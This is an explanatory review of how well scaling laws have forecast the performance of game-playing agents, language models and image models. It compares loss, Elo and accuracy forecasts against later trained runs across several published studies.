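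In 2023, Michaud and colleagues proposed that language models learn separate skills in order of frequency, and that larger models perform better because they have the capacity to learn rarer skills. If skill frequencies follow Zipf's law, the loss follows a power law in model size. The AlphaZero agents behaved partly as this theory predicts. In Connect Four, their errors in predicting results were larger for rarer positions, and larger networks had lower errors. Difficulty doesn't explain why errors were lower for frequent positions, because these come early in the game and take a solver far longer than the rare ones.

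The team then changed the frequencies to test whether the scaling law would change too. AlphaZero's temperature setting determines how randomly it picks among good moves. Lowering it in Connect Four matches made the frequency curve steeper and also changed the size exponent. Agents were equally likely to pick an optimal move throughout the range the team used, so the team concluded that the frequencies caused the change in the exponent. At the lowest temperatures, however, a few games repeated so often that they made up 75 to 90% of all positions, which makes the effect of the other positions hard to judge. The theory also can't predict the measured exponents. It gives the size exponent as α − 1, which is zero or negative for the α values found here, and it predicts loss, which has no simple relation to Elo.

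The frequency curves of Oware and checkers differ from those of Connect Four and Pentago because players remove pieces from the board. Many games end in one of a few nearly empty positions, such as the 992 ways to place two kings on a checkers board. These endings become some of the most frequent positions in training, but they matter little for strength because the search can usually find the best move without help from the network. In Oware, they make up over 80% of the positions beyond about rank 164. In Connect Four and Pentago, players only add pieces, and there are too many possible final positions for any to be common.

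Neumann and Gros found that larger Oware networks predicted game results better than smaller ones in late positions but worse in early positions. As their largest network trained, its error on late positions kept falling, while its error on early positions fell, levelled off and then rose.

They suggest that the cause is a difference in how stable the training targets are. The result of an opening position changes as the agents improve, but a position with three seeds left has almost the same result whoever plays it. Earlier research had found that changing targets can leave some neurons permanently inactive. A large network that has fitted thousands of endings might then fail to relearn the openings, because doing so would mean losing some of those endings. A small network fits few endings, so it has less to lose.

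The evidence for the frequency explanation is a correlation in two games, and it is much clearer in Oware than in checkers, where the share of late positions rises gradually. Removing all late positions from the training data is not enough to solve the problem. Most distinct positions occur only once, and the analysis left these out because their frequencies can't be estimated. The frequency explanation also doesn't rule out the 2022 explanation, since requiring a new network to beat the old one may also keep the targets more stable. Neumann and Gros note that chess and Go games do not converge on a small set of endings, because a Go board is usually full of stones at the end and checkmate can come with many pieces left. If they are right about the cause, large networks for those two games should be less prone to this failure.

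## Agents that play video games

Elo ratings gave researchers a smooth measure of strength in board games, but they depend on matches between players. Most of the video games used to study scaling have a single player, so researchers usually measure mean episode return, the total reward an agent collects in one game, averaged over many games.

This average need not rise smoothly with compute. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) gives the example of Starpilot, a side-scrolling shooter in which the agent earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for reaching the end of the level. Averaging 5 or 10 points takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but averaging 15 or 20 takes little more, so the learning curve rises unevenly. Other scores have an upper limit. In CoinRun, the agent earns 10 points for collecting the coin at the end of the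 level and nothing otherwise, so no agent can average more than 10.

### Intrinsic performance

Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI measured an agent's performance by the compute needed to reach its score, instead of the score itself. They trained a family of networks of different sizes in the same way. An agent's intrinsic performance is the least compute with which any network in that family reaches the same average score. For example, if the family needs at least 10^15 operations to average 15 points in Starpilot, every agent that averages 15 points has an intrinsic performance of 10^15, however much compute its own training took.

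On the compute frontier, intrinsic performance equals compute by definition, so the frontier is a straight line however the game awards points. The team could then study how performance depends on network size and experience separately. They fitted

I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E),

where I is intrinsic performance, N the number of parameters and E the number of interactions, meaning steps the agent takes in the game. The first term is the shortfall from having too small a network, and the second is the shortfall from too little experience. The other letters are constants, and the definition of I fixes β once α_N and α_E are known.

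The formula also gives the best network size for a compute budget. If compute C is proportional to N·E, then E can be replaced by C/N. Making the right-hand side as small as possible for a fixed C gives

N ∝ C^(α_E/(α_N + α_E)).

The team measured this exponent in three games from Procgen, a collection of simple video games with randomly generated levels, and in a one-on-one version of the strategy game Dota 2. They also built an artificial task in which an agent earns rewards for naming handwritten digits. The last column of the table is calculated from the exponents, which come from networks of different widths.

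| Environment | Exponent for best network size | Extra compute that justifies a network 10 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, easy / hard | 0.46 / 0.43 | 150 / 210 times |
| Starpilot, easy / hard | 0.65 / 0.54 | 34 / 71 times |
| FruitBot, easy / hard | 0.40 / 0.42 | 320 / 240 times |
| Dota 2 | 0.76 | 21 times |
| Digit naming | 0.66–0.80 | 18–34 times |

Hilton and colleagues warned against relying on the precise values of their exponents. When they made the networks deeper instead of wider, the exponent fell from 0.65 to 0.51 for easy Starpilot and rose from 0.46 to 0.57 for easy CoinRun. They also took results for several compute budgets from a single training run, although language-model researchers had found that each budget may need its own learning-rate schedule. They thought careful measurement might give about 0.5 everywhere, but called their results inconclusive on this.

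The constant in front of the power law varied far more than the exponent. Dota 2 and the simplest version of the digit task have similar exponents, but a network of a given size needs about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 to reach the frontier. A rule for network size fitted to one game can therefore be badly wrong for another, even if their exponents are similar.

### What intrinsic performance cannot forecast

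Intrinsic performance is poorly suited to forecasting scores. On the frontier, an agent with ten times the compute has ten times the intrinsic performance by definition, but no one knows what score it will get until it is trained. Hilton and colleagues state that they cannot extrapolate to performance levels they have not seen.

The team could use their formula to extrapolate how many interactions larger networks would need to reach scores already in the data. In hard Starpilot, it implies that an infinitely wide network would match the final score of their largest network after about half as many interactions. Even an infinitely wide network would need 18 million interactions to average 20 points, about 10,000 times as many as a human needs. The team did not train a larger network to test these extrapolations.

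Two of the games have a measure that scales smoothly, so their performance can be forecast. In CoinRun, this measure is the ratio of failures to successes, which has no upper limit and falls towards zero as the agent improves. The ratio followed a power law in intrinsic performance, with exponents of 0.40 and 0.48 in the two difficulty modes, though which exponent belongs to which mode differs between the paper's text and appendix. Halving the ratio therefore takes about four to six times as much compute.

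The Dota 2 matches had two players, so Hilton and colleagues could use TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo. Ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, but the strongest agents fell below the line. The researchers suspected that this family of networks had a maximum rating and tried two formulas that included one. The estimated maximums were 35 and 54 points, a gap that corresponds to more than 3,000 times as much compute on the original straight line. The data were not enough to determine the maximum, the same problem that made the error floors of image models uncertain.

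### Forecasts of loss

Imitation avoids the problem of irregular rewards during training. In behavioural cloning, a network learns from recorded games to predict an expert's next action, and its cross-entropy loss measures how much probability it gave to the actions the expert chose. Language models learn to predict the next word similarly, and the loss scales in much the same way for both.

In *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023) measured how loss changed with compute on eight Atari games and on NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game that generates new levels each time it is played. The Atari networks had 1,000 to 5 million parameters and learned to imitate agents that the team had trained. The NetHack networks had 200,000 to 200 million parameters and learned to imitate AutoAscend, a program that follows hand-written rules. For every game,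 the lowest loss at each compute budget followed a power law plus a constant. In NetHack, the network size that gave the lowest loss grew as compute to the power 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.71).

The team then used the NetHack fit to choose a network size of 138 million parameters for 40 billion training samples and to predict the loss that network would reach. Training it takes about 3.3×10^19 operations, about 6.6 times the maximum of 5×10^18 for the runs in the fit. The measured loss matched the prediction almost exactly.

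The match is good evidence that the fit holds for longer training, but not that it holds for larger networks, because the fit already included networks of up to 200 million parameters. The forecast run also used a learning rate that declined over training, which had worked better in the team's tests than the constant rate used for the fit. With the constant rate, the loss might have been slightly higher than predicted.

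Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, extrapolated further in compute and size. Their data was 8.6 years of recorded human play from *Bleeding Edge*, a game in which two teams of four fight. They trained transformers for behavioural cloning and as world models, which predict the next image from earlier images and actions.

The best network size depended strongly on the task and on how the researchers turned images into tokens:

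| Task | Tokens per image | Exponent for best network size |
|---|---|---|
| World model | 256 | 0.49 |
| World model | 540 | 0.62 |
| Behavioural cloning | 540 | 0.32 |
| Behavioural cloning | 1 (a single vector) | 0.66 |

With 540 tokens per image and 10^19 operations, the best world model had 110 million parameters and the best behavioural-cloning model had 11 million. Pearce and colleagues attribute the difference to how much feedback each model gets. A world model learns from its predictions of 540 of the 556 tokens in each time step, whereas a cloning model learns only from the 16 that encode the player's action. The exponents also depended on the fitting method. For cloning with a single vector per image, a second method gave 0.47 instead of 0.66.

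To test the fit for world models with 256 tokens, the team trained one with 894 million parameters, 4.3 times as many as the largest model in the fit, using about 10 times the compute. They report very good agreement with the predicted loss, network size and amount of data. However, they compared the prediction with the point in training where the model's loss came closest to the predicted curve, at about 1.6×10^21 operations, which made the test less demanding. The checks on size and data also amount to one check, because compute is calculated as 6 times parameters times tokens. If compute and size match the rule, the amount of data must match too.

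A small gap in loss remained, which Pearce and colleagues attributed to limited tuning of the largest model. By the chosen point, that model had seen the training data about three times. They relied on earlier language-model research showing that up to four passes do little harm. They did not train a larger cloning model, so the extrapolation supports only the world-model law.

There are few similar tests at the size of current agents. *Lumine* (2025), which describes agents for 3D open-world games, compares models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model had consistently lower loss and kept improving on a benchmark, but two sizes are too few to establish the shape of a scaling curve.

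### Forecasts of game score

A correct forecast of loss is useful for choosing an agent only if lower loss means better play. Pearce and colleagues reanalysed Tuyls and colleagues' results and found correlations between loss and score stronger than −0.94 in every game they examined. In their own world models, loss had correlations of about 0.8 with two measures of how closely generated video matched real play. They did not measure how well any of their cloned agents played.

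Tuyls and colleagues did fit game scores directly, with

R = 1/(a·C^(−γ) + b),

where R is the average score. As compute grows, the score approaches a ceiling of 1/b. In Atari, that ceiling was the score of the expert the network was copying. In all the games but Space Invaders, the agents had already reached it, which left nothing to forecast.

NetHack scores had room to improve, and the team forecast them for two larger agents. The recommended sizes were 32 million parameters for 40 billion samples and 45 million for 55 billion. These forecasts extrapolated compute by factors of about 1.5 and 3, less than the loss forecast did. Both agents scored slightly higher than predicted, which the team thought might be due to the better learning-rate schedule. They trained each agent only once, so chance could also explain some of the difference.

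For 40 billion samples, the best network size according to the loss fit was more than four times the size according to the score fit. Noise in the scores may explain the difference, since a second fitting method gave nearly the same size exponents for loss and score. A developer who wanted the best player could still have used four times as much compute as necessary by following the loss fit.

The best agent scored 7,784 with one of the game's standard characters, compared with 4,504 for the best earlier agent trained only on recorded games. AutoAscend, the program it copies, averages about 17,000, and the fitted curve levels off well below that. Part of the reason may be that the network gets less information than AutoAscend, which keeps track of the whole game. The loss kept falling considerably as Tuyls and colleagues gave the network a longer history, up to 4,096 steps, and it also fell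 when they included the player's inventory. The estimated ceiling therefore depends on the network's inputs, and more compute alone wouldn't remove it.

The same paper makes a much longer extrapolation from a second set of NetHack agents, trained by reinforcement learning with up to 10^17 operations. The team calculated what it would take to reach the average human score of 127,000. One fitting method gave 4.4 billion parameters and 13.2 trillion interactions, and the other gave 67 billion parameters and 0.93 trillion interactions. Both amount to about 5×10^23 operations, roughly 5 million times the largest amount used to train these agents. The two estimates of network size differ 15-fold, and the team left testing the forecast to future work.

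### A test at 100 times the compute

Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the longest tested extrapolation for video-game agents in October 2026. They calculated Elo ratings by comparing the agents' scores on the same 1,024 reserved levels, with a random agent's rating set to zero.

They fitted a straight line to ratings from 10^15 to 10^17 operations in Starpilot and in Craftax, a game in which the agent fights and explores its way down through a dungeon. Then they trained agents with 10 and 100 times as much compute as the largest fitted runs:

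| Game | Extrapolation factor | Predicted Elo | Measured Elo | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 10 | 1,152 | 1,111 | +41 |
| Craftax | 10 | 2,043 | 2,088 | −45 |
| Starpilot | 100 | 1,393 | 1,312 | +80 |
| Craftax | 100 | 2,267 | 2,186 | +81 |

An error of 80 points is modest, since it changes the expected score against an equal opponent from 50% to 61%. The error is larger in terms of compute, because the agents at the largest scale were only as strong as the fitted lines predicted for agents with a bit less than half their compute.

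The rise may also have been slowing. Between 10^18 and 10^19 operations, the rating of agents of the recommended size rose by 210 points in Starpilot and 123 in Craftax, while the lines predicted 241 and 224. At the largest scale the team trained only one network size per game, so the shortfall could have come from saturation or from a poor choice of size. The size rule had worked well at 10^18 operations, where it overestimated the best size by 31% in Starpilot and 3% in Craftax, and following it lowered the rating by at most 25 points.

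Zheng and colleagues also tried to predict the ordinary score. In Starpilot, a straight line fitted the small runs well but extrapolated much worse than the Elo line. In Craftax, it did not fit even the small runs, and its error at 10 times the compute was very large. The Elo line could not have predicted an agent's score either. The largest Craftax agent reached 54.0% on the benchmark, more than double the previous best published result of 20.6%. It trained on 135 billion frames, compared with 4 billion for the agent that held the previous record.

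In Craftax, a change in the agent's behaviour can also disrupt a trend. A larger network beat a smaller one at 10^14 operations, the smaller one did better at 3×10^14, and the larger one led again at 10^15. Zheng and colleagues suggest that agents first learn to fight enemies for rewards and later learn to enter the dungeon, which gives a larger reward. On the first level they can enter without fighting, so they stop practising combat during the switch. A network that replaces one skill with another needs no extra capacity, and the smaller network gets more practice for the same compute. For this reason, the team left the runs at 10^14 operations out of its Craftax fits for batch size and learning rate. It also doubts that every game has a scaling law.

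## How the record compares with language-model loss

Much of scaling laws' reputation for forecasting comes from language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A model's cross-entropy loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%, and a loss of 1.7 to about 18%.

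### Forecasts of language-model loss

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted language-model loss as L = (3.1×10^8/C)^0.050, where C is compute in petaflop-days (8.6×10^19 operations each), according to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026). Ten times as much compute therefore lowers the loss by 11%. GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of the same year, took about 3,600 petaflop-days, so the formula gives it a loss of 1.76. The curve published with GPT-3 has an exponent of 0.048 and gives 1.73. The comparison is approximate because the two sets of models were trained on slightly different text.

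OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a much longer extrapolation. OpenAI fitted L = a·C^b + c, a power law with a floor, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It used the fit to predict GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. It made the prediction shortly after the run started, without using partial results. OpenAI describes the accuracy as high and shows the match in a chart, but does not state the size of the error. It published the forecast only together with the result.

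Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, published enough detail to check. Developers often train a small model on far more text than is best for its compute, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. The team wanted a law that covers this case as well. They started from a formula with one term for too few parameters N and another for too few tokens D:

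L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−α).

Training takes about 6·N·D operations. Writing M for the number of tokens per parameter turns the formula into

L = E + (a·M^η + b·M^(−η))·C^(−η), with η = α/2.

Once the floor E is subtracted, changing M moves the curve up or down on logarithmic axes but doesn't change its slope. Gadre's team fitted the four constants to five runs that took about 100 GPU-hours in total, the largest with 411 million parameters. They then predicted the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens, and one with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion. These runs used about 370 and 280 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit. Both predictions were off by 0.7% of the loss. At an exponent of 0.05, the loss falls by about a quarter over such an increase in compute, so assuming no change would have given a much larger error.

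This was a backtest. The team first trained 435 small models to find good settings, removed a group that lay off the trend, and chose four configurations that followed the rest closely. At that stage they also checked that the trend matched the two larger model sizes.

### The size rule that failed

The weak point in the language record is the rule for dividing compute between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan's team concluded that the best number of parameters grows with compute C as C^0.73. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues, who built Chinchilla, found that parameters and tokens should grow about equally, each as C^0.5. With 100 times as much compute, the model would be 29 times larger and the training text 3.5 times longer under the 2020 rule, while both would grow tenfold under the 2022 rule.

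Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had measured exponents near 0.7 for images, video and mathematics too in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), and thought the rule might be almost universal. But they also showed that their fitted laws contradict each other at large scale. The law for compute eventually predicts a lower loss than the law for data allows, so at least one of the laws had to fail. They suggested that the balance between model size and data might change.

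A loss forecast can be accurate even if the rule for choosing model size is wrong, because loss changes little near the best split between model size and training data. Gadre's team found that runs with 10, 20, 40 and 80 tokens per parameter all lay roughly on the compute frontier. The 2020 work therefore predicted loss better than it predicted the best model size. The size rules for board games and video games could be wrong in the same way, since researchers derived them from similar fits.

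### Comparing the misses in units of compute

Misses of 0.7% of a loss, 0.7 points of accuracy and 80 Elo points are on different scales. To compare them, the last column uses the published slopes to show how much the compute in the fitted formula would have to change to give the measured result. For language, it uses the exponent of about 0.05 that *Logarithmic-time Schedules* finds in nearly all studies that fit a power law without a floor.

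| Forecast | Extrapolation factor | Miss | Miss as a factor of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with 1.4 billion parameters, loss | 370 | 0.7% | 1.15 |
| OpenCLIP g/14, ImageNet accuracy | 1.5 | 0.6–0.7 points | 1.3 |
| MaMMUT L/14, ImageNet accuracy | 2 | 1.7 points | 1.9 |
| Starpilot agent, Elo | 100 | 80 points | 2.1 |
| Craftax agent, Elo | 100 | 81 points | 2.3 |

The language figure would be higher if the curve had already begun to flatten, but the contrast is large enough that it would remain. The length of the extrapolation cannot explain the contrast either, because the two image-text forecasts extended only 1.5 to 2 times beyond their data and missed by more than a forecast that extended 370 times beyond its data.

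The image-text fits covered a shorter range of compute. The OpenCLIP runs spanned a factor of 290, while the models in OpenAI's GPT-4 chart go down to about 10^−10 of GPT-4's compute. Even relative to the range covered, OpenAI's forecast extrapolated much further.

### Image models scored by their loss

Some image generators work like language models, so researchers can measure the same kind of loss on pictures. Henighan's team trained transformers on about 100 million web images, shrunk to between 8×8 and 32×32 pixels, to predict each colour value of each pixel in turn. The loss followed a power law plus a constant. The table gives the fit for whole images in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. The last two columns apply the fit to a run of one petaflop-day.

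| Image size | Exponent for compute | Floor | Loss above the floor | Share of total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 0.19 | 602 | 4 | 0.7% |
| 16×16 | 0.16 | 2,026 | 43 | 2% |
| 32×32 | 0.10 | 6,806 | 440 | 6% |

Henighan and colleagues interpret the floor as the entropy of the images, so the loss above it measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. As a check, they estimated the floor again from runs with varying amounts of data and got 599 nats for the smallest images and about 2,013 for the middle size, close to the values in the table. They could not estimate a floor for language, even when they included GPT-3.

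On 8×8 images, a forecast of no further change in loss can be wrong by at most 0.7%, the same as the error in Gadre's test. Ten times as much compute lowers the total loss by 11% for language but by only about 1% for 32×32 images. A small percentage error is therefore much stronger evidence of a good forecast for language than for images.

Henighan's results are fits, with no larger held-out run to test them. Studies of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, have also mostly extended the curve. Their loss has a floor above zero because no model can recover the added noise exactly. *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (2025) estimates that floor separately rather than fitting it. For image models of 120 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the fitted law is J = 0.3675·F^(−0.014) + 0.015, where J is the loss and F is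 the number of operations. Ten times as much compute removes only about 3% of the loss above the floor.

Several groups have applied such laws to video. *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers* (2024) used four smaller models to project the loss of a model with 1.07 billion parameters. The developers of *HunyuanVideo* (2024) fitted rules for the best model size and amount of data to image generators of 92 million to 6.6 billion parameters. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) fitted 72 models of up to 1.1 billion parameters, all trained on 10 million samples, with

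L = 0.0596 + 0.1042·N^(−0.2126),

where N is in millions of parameters. The formula gives a loss of about 0.075 for a model with 9 billion parameters, compared with 0.083 at 1.1 billion. That is an advance forecast, and it assumes that 10 million samples are enough for a model eight times larger than any in the fit.

The world model that Pearce and colleagues trained on video-game footage is a better test because they built the larger system. Its loss closely matched the forecast at about 10 times the compute. Loss on image data can therefore be forecast, at least over that increase in compute.

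### Upstream and downstream results

Researchers usually measure loss on the pretraining task and accuracy on downstream tasks, so comparing the two mixes a change of metric with a change of task. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2024) reports both loss and error rate on the same task. Its image generator predicts tokens, and both the test loss and the share of tokens it gets wrong followed power laws in model size and compute.

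A model can also keep improving at another task after its generative loss levels off. Henighan's team fine-tuned their 32×32 image generators to classify ImageNet pictures of the same size. Above about 10 million parameters, the generators' loss was close to its floor, but classification error kept falling as a power law in model size, with no clear floor in the range tested. The team concluded that the last small improvements in loss may reflect much of what a model learns about the content of pictures.

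For large vision transformers, by contrast, ImageNet accuracy flattened while results on other tasks were still improving. Both cases fit the rule that results on a test flatten as the model approaches the lowest error possible on that test. Whether a forecast will hold therefore depends on how much error more compute can still remove, and whether a test is "downstream" is a poor guide to that.

### Language models scored by accuracy

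If language itself made forecasting easy, forecasts of language-model accuracy should be as good as forecasts of loss. Gadre's team tested this on the same models. They assumed that average error on a set of tasks falls as

Err = ε − k·exp(−γ·L),

where L is the loss and the other letters are constants, and put the predicted loss into this formula. The table gives the relative error of the forecasts for models with 6.9 billion parameters. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text.

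| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | Average error over 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 80% | 0.1% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 82% | 2.9% |

The average was easier to predict than single tasks. The OpenCLIP line had shown the same pattern. It predicted the average over five ImageNet variants well, but results on some single test sets moved the wrong way. Predicting Gadre's average also took more compute, about 1,000 GPU-hours instead of 100, and the fit had to include a model with 1.4 billion parameters, which reduced the extrapolation factor to about 24. Without that model, the error on the RedPajama average rose from 0.05% to 10.6%. The team had also kept only tasks on which a model with 154 million parameters scored at least 10 points above chance.

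The Apple study *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* predicted accuracy Q directly from compute C, using −log Q = A/C^α. Its forecasts extrapolated up to 6.7 times beyond the fitted runs and missed by 2 points on average. The errors ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). In a second comparison, the direct formula missed by 1.5 points on average, while formulas that predicted loss first and then accuracy from loss missed by 4.4 to 4.7. The two-step formulas often fitted the small runs better but extrapolated worse, because the errors of the two steps compound.

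In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) isolated the step from loss to accuracy by putting the true loss at every point into the usual S-shaped formula, as if someone had forecast it perfectly. The formula's accuracy predictions were still off by 3.56 points on average over 66 tasks. Its error was about four times as large on model families that were not in the fit as on new runs of familiar models. Accuracy improved steadily with scale on some tasks, levelled off on others and got worse on the rest, and no single curve describes all three patterns. The team's own predictor, a small neural network, reduced the average error to 1.99 points, but it used accuracy data from the first fifth of each run, which is not available before training starts.

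Accuracy can be forecast for much larger models under favourable conditions. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered predictions of its results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. The team predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group, but the predictions for the other five were close. On another test, Hindsight Neglect, performance had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI gave this as an example of a capability that is still hard to predict.

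### Tasks that level off

Language benchmarks also have ceilings like ImageNet's. The Apple team notes that several popular ones contain ambiguous or mislabelled questions, and offers a version of its formula with a maximum accuracy below 100%. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) argues that part of the ceiling comes from the task, and that proofs and code therefore allow higher reliability than creative writing. Extra compute at the time of answering may not help either. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) tracked image questions that its method had classed as limited by a ceiling. Among the quarter of results with the most compute, 85% still had accuracy below 20%.

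Estimated ceilings can also move. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected scores for about 7,000 models on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve relating pre-training compute to the score that only the best 2% of models with that much compute exceed. Curves fitted to earlier models described the next generation well on four benchmarks. These tests stayed within the range of compute already fitted, so they show that the curves hold over time but do not test extrapolation to larger models.

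Mathematics was the main exception. In a separate fit, Zhang's team estimated the best score a 13-billion-parameter model could reach on hard competition problems, and the estimate rose from 3% for the earliest models in the data to 94% for the latest. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, the same estimate rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept their advantage. Better training methods raised the limit for mathematics at a fixed model size, as better image-text pairs did for CLIP models. In both cases, the limit estimated in a given year applied only to the methods of that year.

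### Training data

In both language and vision, a forecast of loss holds only for one mixture of training data. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that pre-training data had a large effect on how loss on one data set relates to loss on another, while architecture and tokenizer had little. For models trained on filtered English web text, Gadre's law became unreliable on computer code but still worked on German. The Apple team's models scored at chance level on code and mathematics when trained only on web text.

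Researchers can sometimes correct the forecast with little extra training. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) proposes reusing the curve fitted on the old data and training only a few models on the new data. In its example, the alternative was to fit a complete new law to eight runs.

The successful language forecasts all kept the training method the same, and Gadre's also kept the data the same. Many image comparisons did not, including those with ViT-22B and the later CLIP models. Image forecasts improved when researchers kept the recipe fixed, as in the backtest of the 2021 vision transformers. Part of the apparent gap between language and vision therefore comes from comparing controlled tests with uncontrolled ones.

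### Metric or modality

The table sets the checked forecasts side by side, using only tests in which researchers kept the training recipe close to the original.

| Domain | Forecasts of loss | Forecasts of accuracy, score or rating |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.7% miss at 280 to 370 times the compute | 2 points on average at up to 6.7 times, and 0.5 to 5.6 points on single tasks |
| Images | Close agreement at 10 times, for the video-game world model | 0.3 to 1.4 points with a floor and 0.8 to 3.1 without, at up to 5.7 times, for CLIP and MaMMUT |
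| Games | Almost exact at 6.6 times, for NetHack imitation | 41 to 81 Elo points at 10 to 100 times, and a very large miss on the Craftax score at 10 times |

Accuracy forecasts for language and for images had similar errors when extrapolated over similar distances. Within language, accuracy forecasts were much less reliable than loss forecasts, even though they were extrapolated much less far. Most of the contrast with language-model loss therefore comes from the metric, not the kind of data.

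Loss has two advantages over accuracy. It is averaged over a very large number of tokens, and it reflects every small change in probability, whereas accuracy on a question changes only when the model's preferred answer does. Language loss is also still far enough above its minimum that predictions did not require knowing the minimum exactly. Averaging accuracy over many tasks provides some of the same benefit as averaging over tokens, which explains why Gadre's 17-task average was so much more predictable than HellaSwag. Elo also reflects small improvements to some extent, at least until agents approach perfect play.

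The kind of data explains a smaller part of the difference, though the evidence doesn't show exactly how much. Loss on photographs shrunk to a few pixels has a floor that billion-parameter models nearly reach, and ImageNet's labels set an error floor of roughly 9%, while no one has yet measured a floor for ordinary text. The world model's forecast also went only 10 times beyond its data. Extrapolating image loss by a factor of 300 and checking the forecast against a trained model, with the floor subtracted, would show whether image loss is as predictable as text loss over the range of the best-known language forecasts.
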